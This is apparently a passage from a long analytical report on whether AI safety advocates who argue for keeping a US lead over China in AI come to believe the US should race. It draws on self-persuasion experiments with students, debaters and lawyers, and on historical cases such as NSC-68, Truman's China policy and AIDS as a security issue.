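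Suppose the advocate reads an ambiguous report on a Chinese laboratory and tells a hawkish Senate aide that it describes a bid for military advantage. If she only wants the aide's support, she should still remember the report as ambiguous. But if she respects his knowledge of China and wants them to agree about what is happening there, she may later remember the report as saying what she told him. Her attitude might shift from the first to the second over three years of working together. Misremembering several reports would then make it easier for her to conclude that the United States should race, but it wouldn't by itself mean she had accepted that conclusion.

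### Self-deception in order to persuade

The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers has argued that people deceive themselves because those who believe their own story are better at convincing others. Smith, Trivers and von Hippel tested this idea in *Self-Deception Facilitates Interpersonal Persuasion* (2017). They offered people money for writing persuasively about a stranger, and asked some to present him as likeable and others as unlikeable. The writers first watched short videos of him behaving well or badly, and could stop watching whenever they wanted.

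Writers who had to make a man sound likeable stopped watching videos of him sooner if the flattering ones came first. They also ended up with a better opinion of him, and readers found their essays more convincing. Something similar happened in the opposite direction when writers had to make him sound unlikeable. The writers had deceived themselves by stopping once they had what they needed.

Dissonance theory predicts that a large reward for making an argument should protect the advocate's beliefs, but on this explanation a large reward for making it convincingly gives her a motive to believe it. An advocate preparing for a hearing can also choose what she reads and stop once she has found enough alarming facts about Chinese AI, whereas Greenwald's students had to judge the same ten arguments whichever side they expected to take. On the other hand, the writers in the 2017 experiment knew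 nothing about the stranger beforehand, while an advocate may have studied AI policy for years.

### How well the findings hold up

A 2014 meta-analysis of studies on counterattitudinal advocacy (arguing against one's own view) seemed to support the dissonance experiments. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, give its average effect as d = 0.51, or about half a standard deviation. These experiments usually compare people who all argue against their own view but have weaker or stronger outside reasons for doing so. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how much arguing changes people's views compared with not arguing.

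It may also be too high. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) collected 104 earlier studies in which people wrote essays against their own views, some with more freedom to refuse than others. The median study had 13.5 people in each group. Reliably detecting a typical effect in social psychology takes about 86 per group, and none had that many. Small experiments produce erratic results, and if researchers publish mainly the successful ones, the average published effect will be larger than the real one. None of the 104 studies had an analysis plan registered in advance.

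The 2024 replication was much larger, with 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. The researchers registered their plan in advance and based the design on a 1983 experiment with just 30 students. At nearly every laboratory the subject was a rise in tuition fees, which students strongly opposed. The researchers assigned each student at random to one of three groups:

- Students in the high-choice group wrote arguments for raising fees after the experimenter had reminded them that they were free to refuse.
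- Students in the low-choice group wrote the same kind of arguments, but the experimenter simply told them to begin.
- Students in the neutral group were also free to refuse, but wrote about other policies that the university should look into.

Most students had given their opinion of the fee rise at least a week earlier. On a nine-point scale, the high-choice group became 1.00 point more favourable, the low-choice group 0.97 and the neutral group 0.47. Dissonance theory, as most researchers had understood it, predicted that the high-choice group would change more than the low-choice group, because high-choice students could not blame the experimenter for what they had written, but the difference was close to zero. Students who wrote in favour of the fee rise did change about half a point more than the neutral group, who wrote about something else (d = 0.31).

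Critics of the replication argued that the low-choice students had felt too free. These students rated their freedom to refuse at 4.44 out of 9, against 6.50 in the high-choice group, so perhaps both groups experienced dissonance. Sleegers and colleagues replied that low-choice groups in nine earlier studies had felt even freer, and researchers had still interpreted those results as supporting the theory. Other critics reanalysed the data and found that students who felt freer had changed their attitudes more. Feeling free could have caused the change, but the students who most hated the fee rise may have felt less free to refuse and also been less likely to change their attitudes.

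The researchers have not settled why writing the essay changed opinions. Sleegers told the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* that one of the findings "tends to support the core hypothesis" of dissonance theory. Students who wrote in favour of the fee rise reported more discomfort and inner conflict than the neutral group, which Vaidis and colleagues take as evidence against Bem's explanation. But in the high-choice group, those who felt most uncomfortable ended up less favourable to the rise. If students had changed their opinions to relieve discomfort, the most uncomfortable would more likely have ended up more favourable. Argument generation fits the results more easily, because it requires neither discomfort nor a free choice. However, the experiment was not designed to separate the explanations.

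The replication is less reassuring for the strategic advocate than the Stanford experiment. Although the low-choice students had a ready excuse for what they wrote, their opinions changed about as much as those of the high-choice students. The excuse "I only say this to get the meeting" may therefore protect her beliefs less than dissonance theory suggests. However, the replication varied students' freedom to refuse and did not test the effect of a large reward. The change was also small. Students who wrote in favour of raising fees rated the idea about 2.6 out of 9 afterwards, so they still firmly opposed it.

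### Arguing for what one already believes

Few of the advocates on record were clearly arguing against their own views. Many have long accepted that the United States should keep a lead (claim 3) without wanting it to speed up (claim 4). Experiments on pro-attitudinal advocacy (arguing for a view one already holds) fit their case more closely.

Briñol, McCaslin and Petty (2012), in *Self-Generated Persuasion*, compared people trying to convince someone else with people trying to convince themselves. Across four studies, people arguing for a view they already held persuaded themselves more when they addressed someone else, but the reverse was true for a view they opposed. The researchers attributed the difference to effort, since people worked harder where they expected persuasion to be harder. An advocate who already mildly favours an American lead should therefore strengthen her own view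 most when she works hard to win over a sceptical committee.

It may also matter who else holds the view. In *Devil's advocate or advocate of oneself* (2001), people who argued for their own opinion persuaded themselves more if it was the majority's opinion than if it was a minority's. For people who argued against their own opinion, speaking for a minority had the stronger effect. The two versions of the task produced similar arguments, and the results suggested that the effect depended on how similar people felt to the group they were speaking for. In Washington, wanting to beat China is the majority view. Two advocates could therefore give the same speech and change by different amounts if one already leans towards the majority and feels at home among security officials and the other does neither.

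In his experiment, Greenwald scored the students' judgements of the ten arguments from −10 to +10, according to which side the judgements favoured. The two camps' average scores were 5.44 points apart in the control group and 7.95 points apart among students who expected to defend their own side. Preparing to defend a view may therefore make people less fair to opposing arguments, which could be one way existing views harden, but Greenwald did not consider the evidence conclusive.

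The type of argument could matter too. *Why Moral Advocacy Leads to Polarization and Proselytization* (Abeywickrama, Rhee and colleagues) describes asking people to defend their own views on moral or practical grounds. In a study of 218 people, those who appealed more to values such as loyalty, authority and fairness tended to become more extreme. An advocate who talks about the survival of the free world might therefore be more likely to become extreme than one who talks about the price of lithography machines. The finding is tentative, because the limitations listed in *Pro-attitudinal advocacy, depolarization, and communicative intentions* (Abeywickrama, 2020) include a failure to replicate this link, no control group and no basis for causal conclusions.

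Experiments of this kind usually measure people's opinions on the position they argued for. They can suggest that an advocate who keeps defending an American lead will become more convinced that America needs one. They do not show that she will also come to favor speeding up development. She might, because the worse she thinks it would be for China to lead, the more risk from hurried development she may accept to prevent it. But she could also become more convinced about the lead and still reject racing.

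### From a five-minute essay to a career

Most of these experiments used students, who argued once about something that had little to do with their careers. In the 2024 replication, they wrote for three to five minutes and gave their opinions right afterwards. An advocate may make the same argument every week for six years, to people who can affect her career. Repetition and social rewards could make the effect on her beliefs much larger, but the effect could also be smaller, because she knows the subject well, has probably heard the best objections and may have had a settled opinion before she arrived in Washington.

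Psychologists disagree about how an issue's importance to the arguer should affect attitude change. Sarup (1981), in *Role playing, issue importance, and attitude change*, notes that dissonance theory and two rival theories make competing predictions. There is a little more evidence on how long the effects last. Greenwald cites two studies from the 1960s in which opinions changed more lastingly when people argued for a position themselves than when they only heard someone else argue for it. *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a commentary on the failed replication, discusses military conscription, fraternity hazing and prophetic groups, where people commit themselves to far more than writing an essay.

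Advocates also choose their work, whereas the students in the experiments were assigned a position. Someone who takes a job making the case for American leadership in AI may already be more open to that case than someone who turns it down. Debating tournaments avoid part of this problem, because organisers can assign sides at random to people who are practised at arguing and want to win.

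## Studies of debaters, lawyers and negotiators

At an international debating competition, the organisers announce a motion, randomly assign teams to argue for or against it, and give everyone 15 minutes to prepare without looking anything up. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four of these competitions between 2019 and 2021. The debaters averaged more than two years' experience.

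Unlike advocates in Washington, these debaters could not choose the side they already favoured, so the two sides should start with the same views on average. A survey before the first motion found that they did. If the sides' average views differ 15 minutes after the debaters learn their sides, the assignment almost certainly caused the difference.

### How far the debaters moved

The researchers surveyed debaters again just before and just after each debate, and measured three things:

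- **Factual beliefs.** Debaters gave the probability that a statement was true, where its truth would help one side. For a motion regretting the EU's freedom of movement, one statement was that more than 35% of UK citizens in a 2018 survey thought the Schengen Area had more disadvantages than advantages for the UK.
- **Confidence.** Debaters gave the probability that teams supporting the motion would win at least half of the other debates on it. Leaving out their own debate meant that they were judging the strength of the case and not their own skill.
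- **Attitudes.** Debaters divided up to €10 between a neutral charity and one whose cause matched one side of the motion. The researchers then paid out some of these donations.

When debaters reported their factual beliefs and confidence, accurate answers raised their chance of winning a prize. If a debater reported a probability of r% that a statement was true, her chance of winning was 1 − (R − r/100)², where R is 1 if the statement was true and 0 if it was false. A debater who answered 70% had a 91% chance of winning if the statement was true and a 51% chance if it was false. Reporting her honest opinion gave her the best chance, so exaggerating out of loyalty to her side would cost her money on average.

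Before anyone spoke, the two sides' factual beliefs already differed by 7.2 percentage points, with each side's beliefs favoring its own position. Their confidence differed by 5.9 points. These are gaps between opponents, so each side had moved only a few points from a neutral view. Judges at the online competitions, who had no side to defend, answered the same factual questions, and their average fell between the two sides.

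Donations hardly differed before the debate. An earlier version of the study, *Self-Persuasion* (2019), covered only the two in-person competitions and reported that attitudes had shifted too. The effect on donations disappeared at the two online competitions, possibly because debaters paid less attention to the donation question, which came last and was the most complicated.

The debate itself did not close the gaps. Online debaters could list 3.5 arguments for the other side afterwards, up from 2.8. But after an hour of listening to skilled opponents, the sides still differed by 5.1 points in their factual beliefs and 7.9 in their confidence, and there was now a small but statistically significant difference in donations. None of the three gaps had changed by more than chance could explain. The study could have missed a modest change, although it had a 79% chance of detecting a halving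 of the gap in factual beliefs. At the online competitions, about four-fifths of the factual gap remained the next day.

The gap in factual beliefs was smaller among more experienced debaters (4.1 points) than among less experienced ones (10.0 points), but the gap in confidence was about 6 points in both groups.

The effects, measured in standard deviations, were about a fifth of the average in earlier laboratory studies. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that journals may have favoured striking laboratory results, and that laboratory researchers may have picked topics likely to produce them. The effect varied a lot by topic. Factual beliefs moved more than three times as far as average on whether to hire private military companies against terrorism, and did not move towards the assigned side at all on a couple of other motions. It is therefore risky to predict the effect of arguing about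 China from an average over other subjects.

### Law students and lawyers

Practising lawyers tend to be too confident in their clients' cases, but they also choose their field, side, firm and clients. To remove these choices, Eigen and Listokin (2012), in *Do Lawyers Really Believe Their Own Hype, and Should They?*, studied moot courts at four American law schools over two years. In these contests, students argued an invented or simplified case before judges and were randomly assigned a party to represent. Afterwards, they overwhelmingly thought that the law favoured the side they had represented. According to a later study by the law professor Holger Spamann, the students had put in more than 30 hours' work, far more time than a debater spends on one position.

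The bias can appear in far less than 30 hours. Spamann (2020), in *Extension*, assigned law students to a side in a classroom exercise and found that their predictions favoured it within 40 minutes.

It is unclear whether people argue a case better when they believe it. Debaters whose beliefs happened to match their side scored slightly higher, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. In the moot courts, Eigen and Listokin found that legal writing instructors judged that their overconfident students did worse. An advocate may therefore gain nothing from coming to believe her case.

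Expecting to argue can be enough to change someone's views, as it was in Greenwald's experiment with students. *The automatic influence of advocacy on lawyers and novices* (Melnikoff and Strohminger, 2020) reports ten experiments, most of them about a fictional executive called Harrison who was accused of embezzlement. In one, participants were told whether he was guilty, then assigned to prosecute or defend him in a simple computer game. Nobody had to think up an argument, and defenders only had to press the space bar when the word "guilty" appeared. Participants also read about five good and five bad things Harrison had done, and said which of them reflected his "true self", the deepest part of his character. Defenders chose an average of 3.7 good deeds and 1.9 bad ones, while prosecutors chose 2.4 good deeds and 3.4 bad ones.

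Two of the experiments each asked 200 practising lawyers to imagine working for either Harrison or a chemical company suing him. In the first, the lawyers also wrote about what they would find fulfilling in the work. Harrison's lawyers again took a kinder view of his character than the company's did. The second experiment offered lawyers a chance to win $200 for guessing correctly whether he had stolen trade secrets. The difference between the sides was about half as large. The money may have reduced it, but the second experiment also used different lawyers and different instructions.

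In the one of the ten experiments closest to political work, about 300 people played either the campaign manager of a player called dm88 or a rival candidate. Before making any advertisements, participants saw how honestly dm88 had scored a quiz, and could give dm88 up to five cents for each honest answer and take away up to five for each dishonest one. Managers gave 4.1 cents per honest answer and took away 3.0 per dishonest one, while rivals gave 3.6 and took away 4.2. The experiment had no neutral group, so the result does not separate managers' loyalty from rivals' hostility. Managers also earned $5 if dm88 won, which may have made them generous whether or not they planned to argue for anyone.

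These results apply to people who understood their role. According to *Reporting Summary* (Melnikoff, 2020), the researchers excluded 593 people, or 16% of respondents, for failing attention checks, some of which asked which side they were on. Judging a stranger's character is also very different from judging whether the United States should race China, and participants knew nothing about Harrison or dm88 except what they had just read.

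### Bargaining, and when people learn their side

In the 1990s, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and their colleagues studied how taking a side affects people's sense of fairness. Pairs of participants read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case in which a motorcyclist had sued a driver for $100,000. In each pair, one played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Each privately said what settlement would be fair and predicted what the judge had awarded. The two then tried to agree on a settlement.

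The version most useful for thinking about advocates, published in 1995, varied whether its 94 participants learned their role before or after reading the testimony. When participants knew their role first, the gap between the two sides' ideas of a fair settlement was about $26,000 larger, and the gap between their predictions of the judge's award was about $25,000 larger. Schwardmann and colleagues report that a replication published in 2019 found effects about half as large but still considerable.

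Both groups had the same role and the same money at stake by the time they gave their answers, so the difference must have come from how they read. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) concludes that the bias comes from evaluating information selectively and is an important reason why negotiations fail. The results for debaters give some support to the first conclusion. On average, debaters came up with almost one more argument for their own side than for the other, and this imbalance accounted for an estimated 44% of the effect on their confidence but only 14% of the effect on their factual beliefs.

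This suggests that advocates' beliefs are more likely to change if they learn about a subject after they know which side they will argue. A graduate who takes a job on chip controls and learns about Chinese AI by preparing briefs resembles the participants who knew their side before they read the testimony. Someone who spent five years reading about AI before anyone asked her to argue about China is more like those who read the testimony first.

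Babcock and Loewenstein also studied real negotiators. According to Scientific American's *A Fun DIY Science Goodie*, they wrote to the heads of teachers' unions and the presidents of school boards across Pennsylvania and asked each to list nearby towns comparable to their own. Negotiators use salaries in comparable districts to set teachers' pay, so the choice of towns matters. The survey again found self-serving bias, but it cannot show that the job caused the bias. People who already think teachers are underpaid are more likely to lead a union, and some respondents may have chosen their towns tactically.

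Studies of expert witnesses have the same problem. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* notes that most research on expert bias uses real cases, which show that experts favour the side that hired them but not why. A defence lawyer may hire an expert who already agrees with her. Think tanks also choose whom to hire, so their staff may have agreed with them before joining.

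### What reduces the bias

Trying to be fair does not seem to prevent the bias. Spamann reminded some students that prediction calls for a more neutral attitude than advocacy, and their predictions were just as biased as the other students'. Melnikoff and Strohminger warned participants in one experiment that their role might bias them and that they had to avoid this to succeed. The two researchers concluded from their whole series of experiments that people cannot control the effect.

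At the online competitions, the researchers randomly varied the prize for answering a question accurately between €5 and €50. The larger prize did not shrink the gap in the debaters' factual beliefs. It may have shrunk the gap in their confidence, but the estimate was too imprecise to tell.

Asking people to look for weaknesses in their own case has had mixed results. Spamann reports that writing these weaknesses down eliminated the bias in a 1997 bargaining study by Babcock, Loewenstein and a colleague. But *Cognitive Errors in Litigation*, a guest post on the legal blog Disputing, describes a litigation study in which considering weaknesses did not make predictions more accurate. The results may differ because people in a short bargaining exercise have not yet thought about the other side, while lawyers preparing a real case already know its weak points and have found answers to them. Policy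 advocates are probably more like the lawyers, because hostile staffers regularly point out the weaknesses in their arguments.

A more structured method did no better in a recent experiment. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026) tested a technique developed for intelligence analysts. Users list every plausible explanation, mark in a table how well each piece of evidence fits each one, and prefer the explanation with the least evidence against it. The participants were 159 psychologists and psychology students who knew how German experts assess witnesses' credibility. The researchers told each participant that the defence, the prosecution side or the court had hired them to assess a child's allegation of abuse, and asked half to use the technique.

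Participants working for the defence emphasised evidence against the child's statement more than those working for the prosecution, and the technique did not significantly reduce this difference. However, the three groups' overall credibility ratings did not differ significantly, so there was no clear bias to remove on that measure. The comparison group was also using the standard German method, which already requires experts to test alternative explanations. The technique therefore added little to an existing safeguard, though with 159 people the experiment could have missed a small benefit. Otzipka and Volbert describe earlier experiments in which considering alternative scenarios had no effect or a very small one.

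Reading the evidence before taking a side is the best supported of these remedies, but it is too late for an advocate who has worked in Washington for six years to do that. Her organisation could still have people who don't lobby assess new evidence about Chinese AI, and settle its position before anyone drafts talking points.

### How closely advocates resemble them

Advocates choose their cause, so they mostly defend views they already hold, at least in part, while debaters often have to argue against their own. An advocate who is already sure that America should keep a lead (claim 3) can't become much surer, but her view on whether the country should speed up (claim 4) may still change a lot. Neither these studies nor the laboratory experiments tested whether arguing for one claim changes belief in a related one.

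Advocates also repeat the same argument for years, whereas Schwardmann and colleagues followed debaters only until the next day, and Eigen and Listokin's students worked on their case for weeks at most. Experienced debaters showed a smaller factual gap, possibly because the effect wears off with practice, but this may not apply to advocates, who always defend the same side, while debaters get a new motion and side in every round. Repetition should strengthen the effect if an advocate keeps reading selectively, although each new report on Chinese AI may also move her less than the one before.

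The best hint about longer careers comes from finance. Schwardmann and colleagues cite research showing that financial advisers put their own money into the underperforming funds that earn them commission. This suggests that years of selling something, even with their own money at stake, do not necessarily teach people to discount their own sales pitches. But advisers who already liked a fund may have been more eager to sell it, and Schwardmann and colleagues acknowledge that applying their own findings to other professions is partly speculation.

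Many advocates work among people who agree with them that America must stay ahead. The debaters provide indirect evidence that such company helps sustain a belief. Before the debate, those whose politics matched a motion were 4.6 points more inclined to believe facts in its favour, and afterwards the difference was 1.4 points. The gap between the assigned sides narrowed much less. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that disagreement persisted where debaters had to keep defending a position, which nobody had to do for their own politics. An advocate whose colleagues and contacts keep giving her reasons to defend an American lead should therefore be slower to return to her earlier views. But none of these experiments varied the company people kept, so this remains untested.

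Knowing that competition with China is not her main reason probably only partly protects an advocate, since the debaters, like Greenwald's students, knew their side was arbitrary and were still affected by it. Their judges, who knew the debating world well, predicted the gap in confidence almost exactly and expected an even larger gap in factual beliefs, so the bias can evidently survive in a community that knows about it. But an advocate's long-standing worry about misaligned AI should weaken the effect on claim 4, because most debaters probably had no comparable commitment on the motions they drew, though none of these studies tested this either.

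If advocates respond like debaters, their views of the facts should change before their views on policy. An advocate who thinks there is a 30% chance that China will catch up (claim 1) might move to about 34%, a change equal to half the gap between opposing debaters. Nobody would notice a change of that size in her testimony. It would matter only if it grew with repetition, or if she was already close to deciding that the risk of losing justified going faster.

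Organisations that employ advocates could find out whether the work changes their beliefs by assigning subjects at random, as debating competitions do. For example, several think tanks could each hire a few new analysts willing to work on either chip controls or biosecurity, assign them to one by lot, and survey their beliefs every year. Any later difference between the groups could not be due to analysts choosing their own subjects, though it might still come from the officials whom the chip-control analysts met.

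## Historical cases of leaders and movements held to their own security arguments

Historians can follow officials for decades, while Schwardmann and colleagues followed their debaters only until the next day. Historians also sometimes have private memos and minutes to compare with the officials' speeches. But nobody assigned the officials their arguments at random, so it is hard to know what an official would have believed if he had never made the speech.

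### Blowback

In *Myths of Empire* (1991), the political scientist Jack Snyder asked why some industrial powers kept expanding until they had united other countries against them. He blamed groups such as armed forces and heavy industry, which each stood to gain from part of the expansion and justified it with myths about national security. One such myth is the domino theory, which holds that a small defeat far away will set off a chain of larger ones. Snyder called it "blowback" when a country's leaders ended up acting on such myths themselves.

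Leaders may repeat a myth until they believe it, which is self-persuasion. Or they may never believe it but be replaced by younger people who grew up hearing it and do, which is a form of turnover. For example, the founders of a think tank might talk about beating China only to get meetings, but hire graduates who applied because they want to beat China. When the founders retire, the think tank could be led by people who sincerely hold that goal.

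Duck of Minerva's *China & Snyder’s “Myths of Empire” (1)* (2012), a blog post by the political scientist Robert Kelly, summarises blowback as leaders coming to believe what they say and being slowly trapped by it. Belief and entrapment are different, because a leader can be trapped by an argument he privately thinks is nonsense. Kelly also describes how a country can become more aggressive without either. Several groups that do not want a war each add a belligerent demand to a joint programme, and the result is more hostile than any of them intended. Safety groups and defence hawks could produce something similar in Washington by backing each other's bills.

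Kelly recalls that Snyder's theory was often criticised in graduate classes for not generalising well. Snyder drew it from five countries (Germany, Japan, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union) and accepted that it could not explain empires before industrialisation. A Washington non-profit is very different from the German navy, so the theory is more useful here for distinguishing possible causes than for predicting what advocates will come to believe.

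### How the Truman administration sold the Soviet threat

In early 1947 Britain was about to stop its financial support for Greece and Turkey, and President Truman wanted Congress to provide the money instead. His administration decided that to win over a war-weary public it had to "scare the hell out of the American people", a phrase usually attributed to Senator Arthur Vandenberg. On 12 March Truman told Congress that American national security was at stake, in a speech that became known as the Truman Doctrine. Congress approved the money. Rosenberg (2017), in *Ideo-Affective Politics and the Construction of U.S. Foreign Policy*, uses the administration's archives to trace what followed.

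In January 1950, after the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb, Truman ordered a review of American strategy. Paul Nitze, who ran the State Department's Policy Planning Staff, oversaw the resulting top-secret paper, NSC-68. It described a struggle between freedom and slavery, and a Soviet Union driven by "a new fanatic faith" (*Excerpts from NSC-68*). It called for the United States and its allies to build up their military strength, which was much more than the administration had wanted three years earlier.

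Nitze and his advisers thought carefully about how to sell the paper. Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC 68 and the Dawn of the Cold War* describes how one adviser, Robert Lovett, recommended "Hemingway sentences" and reasoned that a country able to sell every useless article known to man should be able to sell its own story. Nitze had concluded that the United States needed to spend about $50 billion a year on security. *NSC-68*, a chapter of the Nitze biography *America's Cold Warrior*, reports that he left the figure out because, as he admitted in 1953, other officials would never have approved a paper that contained it. The chapter also reports that he said only 1% of the paper's information was really sensitive, and that he had done this deliberately so that the government could release most of it to the public.

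Dean Acheson, the Secretary of State, wrote in his 1969 memoir that the purpose of NSC 68 had been to "bludgeon the mass mind of 'top government'", so he was aiming at his own colleagues as well as the public. Cardwell (2011), in *NSC 68 and the Problem of Origins*, quotes his best-known remark, that if he and his colleagues made their points "clearer than truth", they were doing what most educators do and could hardly have done otherwise. Acheson was admitting, nineteen years after the event, that he had exaggerated, but not that he had thought the threat was false.

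Truman received NSC-68 on 7 April 1950 but did not approve it until 30 September, three months after North Korea had invaded the South. He did not commit to tripling the defence budget until then.

### What the officials believed in private

Nitze seems to have believed most of what he was promoting. In a February 1950 study, he told senior State Department colleagues that the Soviet Union had already committed itself to defeating the United States. He thought Moscow was taking more risks, which made war by miscalculation more likely, but he did not think it was planning a surprise attack. The study made a similar argument to NSC-68 in calmer language. According to the *NSC-68* chapter, the paper's main ideas were consistent with views he had expressed since his time in Japan after the war, when he concluded that American weakness had provoked the attack on Pearl Harbor. He was still sending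 gloomy private memos about American weakness in 1953. He was therefore exaggerating a belief he already held, so promoting it cannot explain how he came to hold it.

Acheson changed his mind about the Soviet Union, but apparently too early for the 1947 campaign to have caused it. In 1945 he was working on a plan to share atomic information with Moscow to avoid an arms race. According to the publisher's description of Chace's *Acheson*, he hardened his views when the Soviet Union demanded bases in Turkey. That dispute came to a head in August 1946, seven months before Truman's speech. A publisher's description is weak evidence of his private reasons, but the order of events is well established.

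Truman is a better candidate for self-persuasion. In 1945 he thought he could trust Stalin, who reminded him of a Kansas City political boss he had been fond of. In 1947 the Joint Chiefs of Staff judged that South Korea was of little strategic interest, and Truman later withdrew American troops. Yet when North Korea invaded in June 1950, he told Acheson that they had to stop it "no matter what". He told an aide that Korea was "the Greece of the Far East", and that if America did not fight, the communists would move into Iran and take over the whole Middle East. He was now using the example of Greece in private, where he did not need to win over Congress.

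Rosenberg argues that the administration stirred up public fear in 1947 and then could not control it. Officials tried and failed to calm people over China in 1949, and by 1950 they had changed their beliefs and interests to match the public mood. However, her theory allows leaders to make this shift for strategic or genuine reasons, so it does not require their private beliefs to have changed. Deborah Larson's *Origins of Containment* (1985) is closer to the laboratory work. Larson drew on Bem's self-perception theory, among others, to argue that the officials' firm Cold War beliefs partly followed from policies they had already adopted.

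Truman also had new reasons to worry by June 1950. The Soviet Union had the atomic bomb, communists had won the Chinese civil war, and North Korea had just invaded South Korea. The invasion reminded people throughout the administration of Germany's attack on Poland in 1939, and it would have done so whatever they had said about Greece. And Truman may have fully believed his 1947 speech when he gave it.

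A historian quoted in *Notes on NSC-68* raises a different objection, arguing that NSC-68 reflected Acheson's fundamental thinking all along and that the government never really put its policy into effect. The government rearmed in late 1950 but never tried to do more than defend the status quo. If officials had talked themselves into believing NSC-68's language about defeating communism, we would expect them to have attempted more.

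### How the rhetoric narrowed the choices on China

In *Useful Adversaries* (1996), the political scientist Thomas Christensen argued that Truman's real priority was an expensive, long-term commitment to Western Europe, which voters were reluctant to pay for. To win their support, Truman described communism as a danger everywhere. Members of Congress who cared more about Asia could then ask why he would not defend China as well. The administration expected Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalist government to lose but kept sending it aid, partly to protect the programme for Europe. Christensen concluded that Truman's policy towards the Chinese communists was more hostile than the one he would have chosen without this domestic pressure.

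In private, officials wanted something quite different. Acheson hoped to drive a wedge between Mao and Stalin, although, according to Asia Society's *How the Events of 1949 Shaped U.S.-China Relations Forever*, he did not expect this to work quickly. Until the Korean War he also hoped that Washington would soon recognise Mao's government. Berglund (2013) notes that by 1950 Truman had decided to stop supporting Chiang, even though a communist invasion of Taiwan seemed imminent. So after three years of speeches about a worldwide communist threat, Acheson still privately treated China and the Soviet Union as separate problems, which is some of the best evidence in the case against self-persuasion. When North Korea attacked, Truman sent the Seventh Fleet to patrol the Taiwan Strait, and the United States ended up protecting Chiang.

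Christensen's explanation works even if nobody in the White House believed the rhetoric, because it requires only that legislators would punish inconsistency. It faces two main doubts. Chen Jian, a historian who worked from Chinese sources, argued that Mao had little interest in good relations with Washington in 1949, so the rhetoric may have ruled out an option that barely existed. Public pressure may also have been weaker than it looks. Ronald Krebs analysed newspaper editorials and found that a Cold War consensus formed only in 1953, too late to have constrained Truman in 1950. Rosenberg replies that editorials are a poor measure of what the public believed.

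The policy of isolating China lasted more than two decades. Hunt (2006), in *Constructing the New China Policy*, attributes this to the anti-communist consensus at home and the rigid views of policymakers such as John Foster Dulles and Dean Rusk, both later Secretaries of State. They look like the sincere successors in Snyder's theory, but both had worked on foreign policy under Truman, so they may have helped spread the argument as well as inheriting it.

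Dulles's public statements are an especially poor guide to what he believed at any given time. About a decade before he took office, he wrote that Americans "need a faith" that would make them strong and give them a sense of mission. Snyder (2003), in *Imperial Temptations*, takes this as evidence that Dulles valued ideals because they helped mobilise support. If so, he may have come to hold rigidly a belief he first recommended for its usefulness. But after attacking Acheson's record during the 1952 election, Dulles privately told him that he had supported most of his policies.

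Rhetoric did not constrain later presidents on every issue. Eisenhower took office in 1953 committed to lower taxes and a balanced budget, and he and Dulles planned to cut billions from defence despite NSC-68. Richard Nixon, who had made his name as an anti-communist, ended the isolation of China by going to Beijing in 1972.

### Being held to an argument without believing it

Political scientists have studied rhetorical entrapment mostly outside military policy. Frank Schimmelfennig's article *The Community Trap* (2001) explains why the European Union agreed to admit the countries of Central and Eastern Europe, although several members expected to lose farm subsidies, regional aid or influence. These members first offered the applicants trade and association agreements without a firm promise of membership. Supporters of enlargement then reminded them that western governments, including their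 own, had for decades called the Community a home for all of Europe's democracies. The reluctant governments could not openly reject that language without losing credibility with the other members. In 1993 they accepted that the applicants could join after meeting certain conditions.

Schimmelfennig found no sign that the reluctant governments had come to want enlargement. They kept bargaining hard over money and transition periods, which suggests that their preferences hadn't changed and they just had fewer arguments they could make against enlargement.

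Krebs and Patrick Jackson set out the mechanism more generally in *Twisting Tongues and Twisting Arms* (2007). They divide an argument into a frame (a claim about what the issue is) and an implication (the policy supposed to follow from it). An opponent can reject the frame, or accept it and dispute the implication. If the audience would accept neither reply, the opponent has to give way, whatever he thinks. Their example is Israel's Druze, an Arab minority whose men serve in the army. Druze leaders argued that people who share the duty of defending the state deserve equal rights, and Israeli politicians who had praised military service as the mark of good citizenship found it hard to refuse them. Krebs and Jackson deliberately leave out motives because they think researchers can rarely observe them.

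Their distinction helps explain where an AI safety advocate stands after years of saying that the United States must keep its lead over China (claim 3). She can no longer easily reject that framing, and companies opposed to regulation have noticed this. But she can still dispute that the country must therefore speed up (claim 4), for example by arguing that chip controls protect the lead better than skipping tests does. Amodei did this in September 2026, when he called for a slower pace while insisting that democracies stay ahead.

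Rhetoric can also change the facts that an argument depends on. Snyder suggests that defeat in Vietnam damaged America's credibility mainly because its leaders had said so often that it would. Similarly, if American officials keep describing AI as a race, Chinese officials may start to treat it as one. Advocates who then support racing would be responding to a real change.

### AIDS as a security threat

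Campaigners against AIDS resemble AI safety advocates more closely than Truman's officials did, because they took a problem that threatened people everywhere and presented it to security institutions. On 10 January 2000, Vice President Al Gore chaired the UN Security Council's first meeting devoted to a health issue. Richard Holbrooke, the American ambassador, had pushed for it. Supporters argued that AIDS would deplete African armies, kill teachers and civil servants, and destabilise whole countries. That July the Council warned in Resolution 1308 that the epidemic might endanger stability and security, though most of the resolution's practical requests concerned training and testing for peacekeepers.

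UNAIDS estimates that annual spending on AIDS in poorer countries then rose from less than $2 billion in 2001 to about $10 billion in 2007. In January 2003, President George W. Bush requested $15 billion over five years for PEPFAR, the largest new programme.

The security argument may have achieved little of this. Bush announced PEPFAR in the same speech that made his case against Iraq, yet he called the programme "a work of mercy" instead of presenting AIDS as a security threat. Evangelical Christians had taken up the cause by then, and in 2001 an Indian manufacturer had offered a year's treatment for about $350, compared with a usual price of more than $10,000. Governments may have paid mainly because they could now save lives cheaply, and the security argument may only have got the attention of officials who normally ignored health.

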